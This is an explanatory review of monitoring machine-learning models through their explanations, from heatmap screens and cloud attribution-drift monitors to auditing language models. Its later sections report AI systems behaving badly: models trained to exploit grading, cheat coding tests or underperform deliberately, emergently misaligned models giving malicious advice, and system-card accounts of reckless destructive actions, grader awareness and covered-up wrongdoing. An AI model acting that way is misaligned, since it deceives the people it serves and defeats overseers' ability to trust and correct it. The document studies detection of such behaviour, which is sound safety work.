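In a test close to a blind experiment, researchers trained a separate network for each digit from 0 to 9, after colouring 20 per cent of that digit's training pictures. They then coloured every validation picture to see whether each network relied on the colour. The score was high for six of the ten networks. Five of these classified fewer than 30 per cent of the coloured pictures correctly, although all ten networks got 98 or 99 per cent of the clean ones right. The colour misled the sixth much less, so its high score may have been a false alarm. Another network had a score close to zero, even though it often mistook coloured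 digits for an 8, as a network relying on the colour would.

Nobody had to interpret a heatmap to calculate these scores, so they are more direct evidence for the third reason than the aeroplanes are. But the researchers' knowledge still helped, because they knew the flaw was a colour and so kept the heatmap's relevance for red, green and blue separate. Software often adds the three together, and someone who didn't know about the flaw might have lost the evidence that way before the screen began.

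On ImageNet, people had to decide which classes contained a suspicious feature. Anders and colleagues examined the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. Among the top 20, the score was a good guide to which classes contained such a feature. In the other two sets it ranked classes essentially at random, and even some of the lowest-scoring classes contained a suspicious feature, so a low score doesn't show that a model is free of them.

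The laptop class stood out because it contained many near-copies of one computer-drawn lid with different printed patterns. Among the mountain bikes, a group of pictures shared a grey border and a watermark. The swimming trunks were less straightforward, because the two groups that contributed most to the score, out of 32, contained good pictures of trunks, while the third contained men's bare upper bodies, which often accompany trunks but shouldn't identify them. Anders and colleagues conclude that a person still has to make the final decision.

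The researchers also tried a simpler monitor that looks for outliers in a network's internal activity, without computing explanations. It was designed to detect backdoors, which attackers create by adding a small mark to pictures from other classes and relabelling them as the target class. When the researchers put a grey patch on 10 per cent of all training pictures and labelled them "airplane", the monitor separated these pictures perfectly from the rest, with an AUROC of 1.0. When the same kind of patch appeared on 25 per cent of genuine aeroplane pictures, the AUROC was just above 0.5, barely better than guessing.

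The difference makes sense, because a frog labelled "airplane" is unusual whatever mark it has, whereas a real aeroplane with a patch still looks like an aeroplane. It doesn't show that heatmaps would have done better, because the researchers then tested SpRAy on other datasets and never tried the two methods on the same fault.

### Flagging a single decision

SpRAy needs a collection of pictures, but a hospital may want a warning about a single patient. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that compares each new decision with the model's usual ones. It assigns relevance to neurons inside the network instead of to pixels, and represents each decision as a list of relevance scores ν, one for each neuron. The paper treats each neuron as a concept, such as "feather" or "red".

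For each class k, the software describes the training decisions as a mixture of bell-shaped clouds:

$$p^k(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i^k\, \mathcal{N}(\nu;\, \mu_i^k, \Sigma_i^k)$$

The centre of each cloud, μ, is a prototype, meaning a typical way of recognising the class. Σ describes the cloud's spread, and λ is its share of the decisions. The flamingo class may need several prototypes, for example for close and distant views. A new decision with a low log p is unusual.

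Suppose a flamingo prototype has relevances of 5 for feathers, 3 for red and 2 for water, and each normally varies by about 1, independently of the others. A new decision has relevances of 5, 0 and 5. The differences are 0, −3 and 3, so the log-likelihood is (0² + 3² + 3²)/2 = 9 lower than at the prototype, which makes the likelihood about 8,000 times lower. Software can flag this decision without knowing what any neuron represents. If someone wants to know why it was flagged, the differences show that the network relied more than usual on water and not at all on red.

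The model's own confidence is the obvious alternative to relevance for flagging errors. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that unfamiliar inputs often produce uncertain predictions, so the output probabilities are already highly informative. Confidence needs no extra computation, whereas relevance requires another pass through the network and a stored description of every class. The extra work is worthwhile mainly if it catches errors that the model makes with high confidence. A useful comparison would therefore set aside the predictions flagged for low confidence and count the errors that the relevance monitor finds among the rest.

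### Rare decisions and wrong decisions

An unusual decision may be sound. The 2019 neural network used the outline of a shipwreck on land as evidence of a boat, which was rare but correct. Young flamingos are grey, so a network that recognises one without using the colour red is no cause for concern. A monitor that flags rare decisions will flag many sound ones like these, and people who keep finding nothing wrong may stop checking.

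The opposite problem, which is worse, arises when most of the data share a fault, so that the faulty decisions are the normal ones. If a classifier recognised 950 boats by the water and 50 by the hull, a screen for unusual decisions would flag the 50 sound ones. The Fisher vector classifier came close to this, since it relied on water in almost every boat picture. SpRAy did rank boats as its second most suspicious class, but only because one or two weakly connected groups stood apart from the main one. The same classifier treated plain, structureless background as evidence of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues could see this on a two-dimensional map of the heatmaps, but it was much less apparent in the eigenvalues.

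Several of the prototypes that Dreyer and colleagues found on ImageNet show faults of this kind. One prototype for "tiger cat" consisted of tigers, and one for "passenger car", which in ImageNet means a railway carriage, consisted of buses. Others showed dogs with tennis balls, or white wolves behind fences. Many pictures of milk cans had a low resolution, so the network used blur as evidence for the class. A monitor built on these prototypes would accept a blurred milk can as ordinary and might flag a sharp photograph of one.

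People found these faults by looking at the prototypes, which show what the model normally does. Someone who understands the subject can therefore find common faults easily by looking at the largest groups, but software that searches for exceptions rarely finds them. Such software would also have missed that the original Clever Hans was watching his questioner, because he did so in every performance.

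### Changes in the incoming data

Another kind of monitor checks whether a model's explanations have changed since training, rather than judging single decisions. Carlos Mougan and colleagues proposed training a second classifier to tell the explanations of old data from those of new data. If it does better than guessing, something that matters to the model has changed. Nobody has to read an explanation or know the right answers for the new cases.

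As a small example of what this could add, let a lending model be f(x) = x₁ + x₂, where x₁ measures income and x₂ measures savings, and both average 0 in the training data. The records also contain a third feature, the applicant's region, which the model does not use.

| Change in the new data | Inputs | Average contributions | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| More applicants from one region | Changed | 0 and 0 | 0 |
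| Income up by 2, savings down by 2 | Changed | 2 and −2 | 0 |
| Income up by 2 | Changed | 2 and 0 | 2 |

An input monitor raises an alarm in all three cases, including the first, which doesn't affect the model. A monitor that tracks average outputs misses the second. The contributions change only in the second and third cases, which are the ones the lender would want to know about.

There is also a limit on what any such monitor can detect. With a fixed model and a fixed explanation method, the explanation R(x) depends only on the input. If its scores also add up to the output, apart from a constant, then the output depends only on the explanation. Processing data can't make two distributions easier to tell apart in principle, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence satisfies

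$$D_{JS}\big(f(x)\big) \le D_{JS}\big(R(x)\big) \le D_{JS}(x)$$

where each term compares old data with new. An ideal monitor of explanations therefore detects every change that an ideal monitor of outputs would, and none that an ideal monitor of inputs would miss. Its advantage is practical. Real monitors have limited data, and a change is easier to notice once the explanations have filtered out irrelevant variation.

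All three monitors miss changes in the correct answer for a given input. If a recession makes borrowers with the same income and savings more likely to default, the inputs, explanations and outputs can all stay the same while the model makes more errors. Only the true outcomes would reveal this, and a lender may wait years for them.

### Using known errors to rank new pictures

If rarity is a poor sign of error, a monitor could instead learn which patterns of explanation accompanied past errors. Achara, Manickam and colleagues tried this in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (August 2026), using five image datasets with planted correlations. In chest X-rays, for example, they made the patient's recorded sex correlate with fluid around the lungs.

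The method compares heatmaps from three models. One is the model being examined, another learned the same task from roughly balanced data, and the third learned to predict the spurious attribute, in this case sex. For each picture, the software finds regions where the examined model's heatmap agrees with the sex model's in ways that the balanced model's doesn't account for, and regions where it agrees with the balanced model's in ways that the sex model's doesn't account for. It then summarises these maps as mixtures of eight recurring patterns.

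Half of the test pictures, with their correct labels, give an error rate ε_k for each pattern k. A new picture's risk is the average of these rates, weighted by how strongly it shows each pattern:

$$\text{risk}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{8} \pi_k(x)\,\varepsilon_k$$

Suppose only two patterns matter, with error rates of 30 and 5 per cent. A picture that is four fifths the first pattern and one fifth the second has a risk of 25 per cent.

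The researchers ranked the other half of the pictures by risk and counted the errors in the riskiest fifth. A random fifth would contain 20 per cent of them. Across the five datasets and two network designs, the riskiest fifth contained between 31.5 and 73.8 per cent. The table gives the results for one design, the vision transformer, along with two simpler scores:

| Dataset | Eight patterns | Agreement with the balanced model | Examined model's heatmaps alone |
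|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 63.5% | 64.8% | 33.7% |
| Chest X-rays | 57.1% | 60.8% | 32.6% |
| Birds | 48.1% | 46.2% | 29.2% |
| Tissue slides | 43.4% | 55.3% | 21.6% |
| Skin lesions | 40.2% | 44.2% | 24.6% |

For the faces, the model was right about 87 per cent of the time, so 500 pictures would contain about 64 errors. The riskiest 100 would include about 41 of them, far more than the 13 expected in a random 100, but the model would still have got most of the flagged pictures right.

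A single number measuring how well the model's heatmap agrees with the balanced model's did better than the eight patterns in nine of the ten comparisons. The patterns may help a person see where a shortcut lies, but they aren't needed to find errors. With this design, the examined model's heatmaps did much worse on their own, so most of the benefit seems to come from comparing the model with a second one.

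An even simpler monitor, which flags every disagreement between the examined model and the balanced model, might work as well. Each task has only two possible answers, so when the models disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. This monitor needs both models but no heatmaps. Achara and colleagues compared their method only with other scores based on heatmaps, so it is unclear whether using the explanations works better than comparing the predictions alone.

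The method also requires someone to suspect the attribute already, have enough data to train a balanced model and know which test answers are wrong. It can rank pictures without anyone reading a heatmap, but it can't discover a fault such as the padded borders. The rankings weren't very stable. When the researchers retrained the models, 26 to 53 per cent of the flagged pictures stayed the same, whereas two random selections would share about 20 per cent.

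### Removing a fault after finding it

Anders and colleagues tried two ways of removing a fault once software had located it. One adds the suspicious feature to training pictures of other classes and continues the training, so that the feature no longer indicates any particular class. On the coloured digits, some networks had fallen to about 10 per cent accuracy when every test picture was coloured. After this correction, all of them reached about 99 per cent, nearly as high as on ordinary pictures.

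The correction's results on ImageNet varied. One network had learned to recognise jigsaw puzzles by the pattern of cuts between the pieces, and its accuracy collapsed when the researchers added that pattern to every picture. The correction raised its accuracy back to about 50 per cent. The correction made almost no difference for the watermark on garbage trucks, but adding that watermark to every picture had hardly harmed the uncorrected network.

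The other method doesn't retrain the network. It finds a direction v in the network's internal activity that distinguishes pictures with the feature from pictures without it, then resets the activity a along that direction to the average of the clean pictures, z:

$$a' = a - v\,v^{\top}(a - z)$$

If the activity is (3, 5), the feature lies along the second number, and that number averages 1 for clean pictures, then the corrected activity is (3, 1).

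Anders and colleagues applied this to a skin-lesion classifier with 82 per cent accuracy. In its training data, colourful plasters appeared only beside harmless moles, so it might mistake a melanoma next to a plaster for a mole. When the researchers added the plaster direction to every picture's activity in a late layer, the average probability of the correct diagnosis fell from 0.97 to 0.11. The correction brought the probability back to 0.96, but only by removing the same direction that the researchers had just added. The heatmaps of real pictures with plasters are better evidence, because they show the relevance moving from the plaster to the mole. A trial on melanomas photographed beside plasters would be better still.

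The correction can also remove too much. The researchers tried to stop a model that classified faces as male or female from relying on shirt collars. The direction they found also responded to uncovered ears, which often appeared in the same pictures. After they added the direction and then removed it, the average probability of "male" was 0.40 instead of the original 0.51.

Achara and colleagues corrected their models by weakening internal activity in regions linked to the shortcut and strengthening it in regions linked to the task. For the vision transformer that examined chest X-rays, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst patient groups was 36.9 percentage points before correction. One correction reduced this gap by 12.8 points and raised overall accuracy by 3.2 points. When the researchers shuffled the regions at random, the gap did not shrink, so the locations mattered. For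 the other network design, the same correction reduced the gap by only 0.1 points.

Software should not automatically remove whatever it flags, even if the correction works perfectly. In the swimming trunks class, the most distinctive group contained good examples, and removing what they had in common could have taken away the evidence that the network ought to use.

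## Reports from systems in use

Some companies already monitor the explanations of models in daily use. In October 2019, a monitoring service alerted Claudiu Gruia, a Google software engineer who worked on models that recommend content to billions of people. An input feature that Google calls F1 had suddenly lost importance, and the model's accuracy had dropped sharply. Gruia quickly retrained the model, which then relied more on two other features, and its accuracy recovered. An infrastructure migration had left F1 missing from many records.

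This account comes from *Monitoring feature attributions* (Taly and Sato, 2021). Nobody had to know what F1 meant to notice that something was wrong, so the case supports the third reason for explaining decisions, detecting erratic behaviour. A count of missing values would probably have revealed the problem too. But a large model may have missing values in many of its features, and Taly and Sato point out that monitoring the inputs doesn't show how much each change affects the predictions.

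This is a single success, and Google published it while introducing attribution monitoring to its cloud customers. Taly and Sato don't say how many alerts turned out to be harmless. If a company checked 100 models every day, and each check had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, its engineers would have to investigate about 365 false alarms a year. Catching one real fault might justify that work for a service with billions of users, but perhaps not for a smaller one.

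### What the cloud providers' monitors compute

Google, Amazon and Microsoft have offered attribution monitoring to their cloud customers. Their monitors compare explanations of live data with explanations of earlier data, so they don't need the correct answers for new cases.

Google's monitor, as Taly and Sato describe it, averages the size of each feature's attribution, ignoring the sign, and raises an alert when that average changes by an amount the customer sets. Suppose a feature contributes either 3 or −3 to every score in the training data, so its average is 3. If the feature is missing from half the live records and contributes nothing there, the average falls to 1.5. But if a feature that always contributed 3 now always contributes −3, the monitor raises no alert, because the average is still 3.

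Taly and Sato also describe a case in which a monitor of attributions misses a total failure. The correct answer is 1 if exactly one of two features is 1, and 0 otherwise, but the model simply outputs the first feature. It is always right in training, where the second feature is always 0, and always wrong in use, where the second feature is always 1. The first feature is 1 half the time in both cases, so its attributions look the same. A monitor of the inputs would catch the change in the second feature, so Taly and Sato recommend running both kinds of monitor.

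Amazon's monitor compares rankings. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* gives the formula for its score, called NDCG:

$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{\sum_i a(f'_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_i a(f_i)/\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here f_i is the feature that ranked i-th in the training data, f′_i is the one that ranks i-th in the live data, and a is a feature's attribution in the training data. The score is 1 if the order hasn't changed, and a score below 0.90 triggers an alert. In Amazon's hypothetical example, a college admissions model has training attributions of 0.70 for the SAT score, 0.50 for school grades and 0.05 for class rank. In the live data the order is reversed. The numerator is about 0.72 and the denominator 1.04, so the score is 0.69, which triggers an alert.

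The same formula misses some large changes. If only the SAT score and the grades swapped places in the ranking, the formula would give 0.93, with no alert. It uses only the order of the live attributions, so the most important feature could lose most of its influence without an alert as long as it stayed first. According to AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations*, an alert also doesn't identify the feature that moved, so an engineer has to look for it.

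Microsoft uses the same score but lets customers choose the threshold. Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* labels the function a preview, a status Microsoft doesn't recommend for production work. The newer version of Google's monitor is also a preview, according to Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring*. Both companies offer attribution monitoring only for models that use tabular data.

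Amazon closed its monitoring service to new customers on 30 July 2026 and plans no new features. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* recommends open-source tools as a replacement, including for attribution monitoring. But its table of seven tools lists functions such as tracking data quality, accuracy and computing costs, and doesn't mention attributions. The closure to new customers may mean that few customers relied on the monitoring, but it doesn't show that the monitoring failed.

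An alert can occur even when the model has no fault. Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* lists seasonal changes in customers' behaviour among the common causes, along with changes to data sources and to other models that supply features. An unsound model may also raise no alerts, because the monitors treat any spurious correlation it learned in training as normal.

### Searching for hidden objectives

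These monitors need a fixed list of named features, but large language models read and write free text. Scoring each input word often does little to explain why a model gave a particular answer, so auditors also examine the model's internal features, for example with sparse autoencoders.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model with a hidden objective: to get high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring. They then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to find it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later study that Marks also worked on. With only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19 to 99 per cent. The result also isn't direct evidence for internal explanations, because some of the techniques Marks and colleagues used need only the text a model produces.

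People can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. The agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It ended every run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

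| Tools | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and the best prompting tool | 58.0% |
| Chat and the second-best prompting tool | 53.2% |
| Chat and a tool that steers internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best prompting tools used a second AI model to write many varied prompts. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. Steering models towards honesty did harm because they often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on those reports.

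Sparse autoencoders did help in one case. By chatting alone, the agent discovered one model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8, because it saw features related to AI governance and criticism of governments and asked about policy. But two of the three best prompting tools each succeeded in 15. The researchers had also used this model while developing their tools, so the results may look better than they would on a new one.

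In another case, a model's hidden behaviour was to write programs that passed specific tests without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent didn't use this evidence. It asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour.

The researchers used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the agent, and a more capable one might have made better use of this evidence. They also gave the models their hidden behaviours through a short period of extra training, which they warn may make the behaviours easier to find than ones that arise unintentionally.

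Access to a model's internals may matter more for other faults. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another 2025 exercise, in which auditors who saw only outputs could not identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

### A feature that rose before the misbehaviour appeared

The best-documented evidence that internal features can give early warning of misbehaviour comes from OpenAI. A language model trained on bad examples in one narrow area may start to misbehave in unrelated ones, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

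Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder that split the activity of GPT-4o into 2.1 million features. They ran the model on n test prompts before and after the bad training, and calculated how much the average activity a of each feature k had risen:

$$\Delta_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[a_k^{\text{after}}(x_i) - a_k^{\text{before}}(x_i)\right]$$

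The researchers took the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most and amplified each one to see whether it caused misbehaviour. The feature with the strongest effect was most active on speech by morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original model produced malicious answers and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed them, which shows that the feature influences the behaviour.

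Researchers in Bonn have since found similar features in other companies' models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, examined four models whose weights anyone can download. Steering single features made sound models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that some other features become less active after the bad training, and that reactivating them can also restore good behaviour. A monitor that checked only for features becoming more active would miss this drop.

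Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples in different proportions to see how early the warning comes. Misbehaviour appeared on their main test when 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature had already risen substantially at 5 per cent, when the test showed no misbehaviour. That rise would give a developer good reason to check the training data, though it doesn't prove that the model with 5 per cent bad data had a hidden fault, since the model might never misbehave in use.

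The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, although this model scored zero on the main test of misbehaviour. Other behavioural tests found that the model had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The feature would have helped a developer who had run only the main test, but it didn't reveal anything that the other tests missed.

In the experiments on bad advice and code, the feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the sound ones. This result is less impressive because the researchers had selected the feature using some of the same misaligned models. They also acknowledge that they already knew what misbehaviour to look for, that it was easy to detect, and that the extra training was brief. When they ranked the features without using their test prompts, the toxic persona and three related features were still among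 the top 100, but someone would have had to recognise their importance among the other 96.

### What developers publish about new models

AI companies publish reports called system cards with their new models. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Its analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that the model was "aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them". Behavioural tests had already revealed the actions, but the internal evidence adds information about their cause, which could affect the remedy. If the model already represents an action as forbidden, teaching it the rule may not help.

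The same card describes a clearer case of something behaviour hadn't revealed, according to a summary by Digital Applied (2026). The model was trained on coding exercises in which it had a high risk of exploiting the grading system. In about 24 per cent of these training episodes, interpretability tools found signs that the model was aware of being graded, though it almost never mentioned this in its text. The awareness affected how the model presented its work, for example through more hedging, but not the code itself. The figure applies only to these exercises, where grading is more likely to be relevant than in most.

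OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) measures how often a model reasons about grading in its written chain of thought. This measure can't detect awareness the model doesn't put into words, so its results aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's. Unlike a written sentence about grading, which anyone can read, an internal feature has to be interpreted. When researchers tested features in small language models, more than half of the names given to those features lacked experimental support. Anthropic's figure can therefore be no more reliable than its method of identifying awareness.

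Anthropic has also screened training records automatically. *Section 4b*, a set of outside notes on its April card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes software that tracked features for concepts such as deception and distress. The software flagged records in which these features were in the 99th percentile of activity, grouped them and picked out the concerning ones. If the percentile is calculated from the same records, each feature will always flag about one in a hundred, however well the model behaves. The number of flags is therefore a poor measure of how often the model misbehaves, but people can use the screen to decide which records to read first.

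According to *White-Box Interpretability*, another part of the notes, features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active in two episodes where earlier versions of the model covered up wrongdoing. This supports the view that the cover-ups weren't accidental, but two episodes can't show how often the same features are active when nothing is wrong.

### What outsiders can check

Developers choose which findings to publish, and they have a commercial interest in showing that they understand their models. Even an honest developer can't report a fault that its behavioural tests and internal tools both missed. OpenAI similarly warned in its September card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

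The *AuditBench* results are more credible in this respect, because several of the researchers work at Anthropic and still reported that internal tools did worse than good prompting. The researchers also knew what was wrong with each model, so they could count how often it was missed.

Outside reviewers can examine how thoroughly a company reports its work. A centre at the Norwegian research institute Simula compared Anthropic's June card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* assesses how transparent and verifiable the documents are, but doesn't test the models. Researchers elsewhere were able to look for the toxic persona feature because they had models they could download and inspect internally. To check the figure of 24 per cent, outside researchers would need Anthropic's training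 records and access to the inside of its model.
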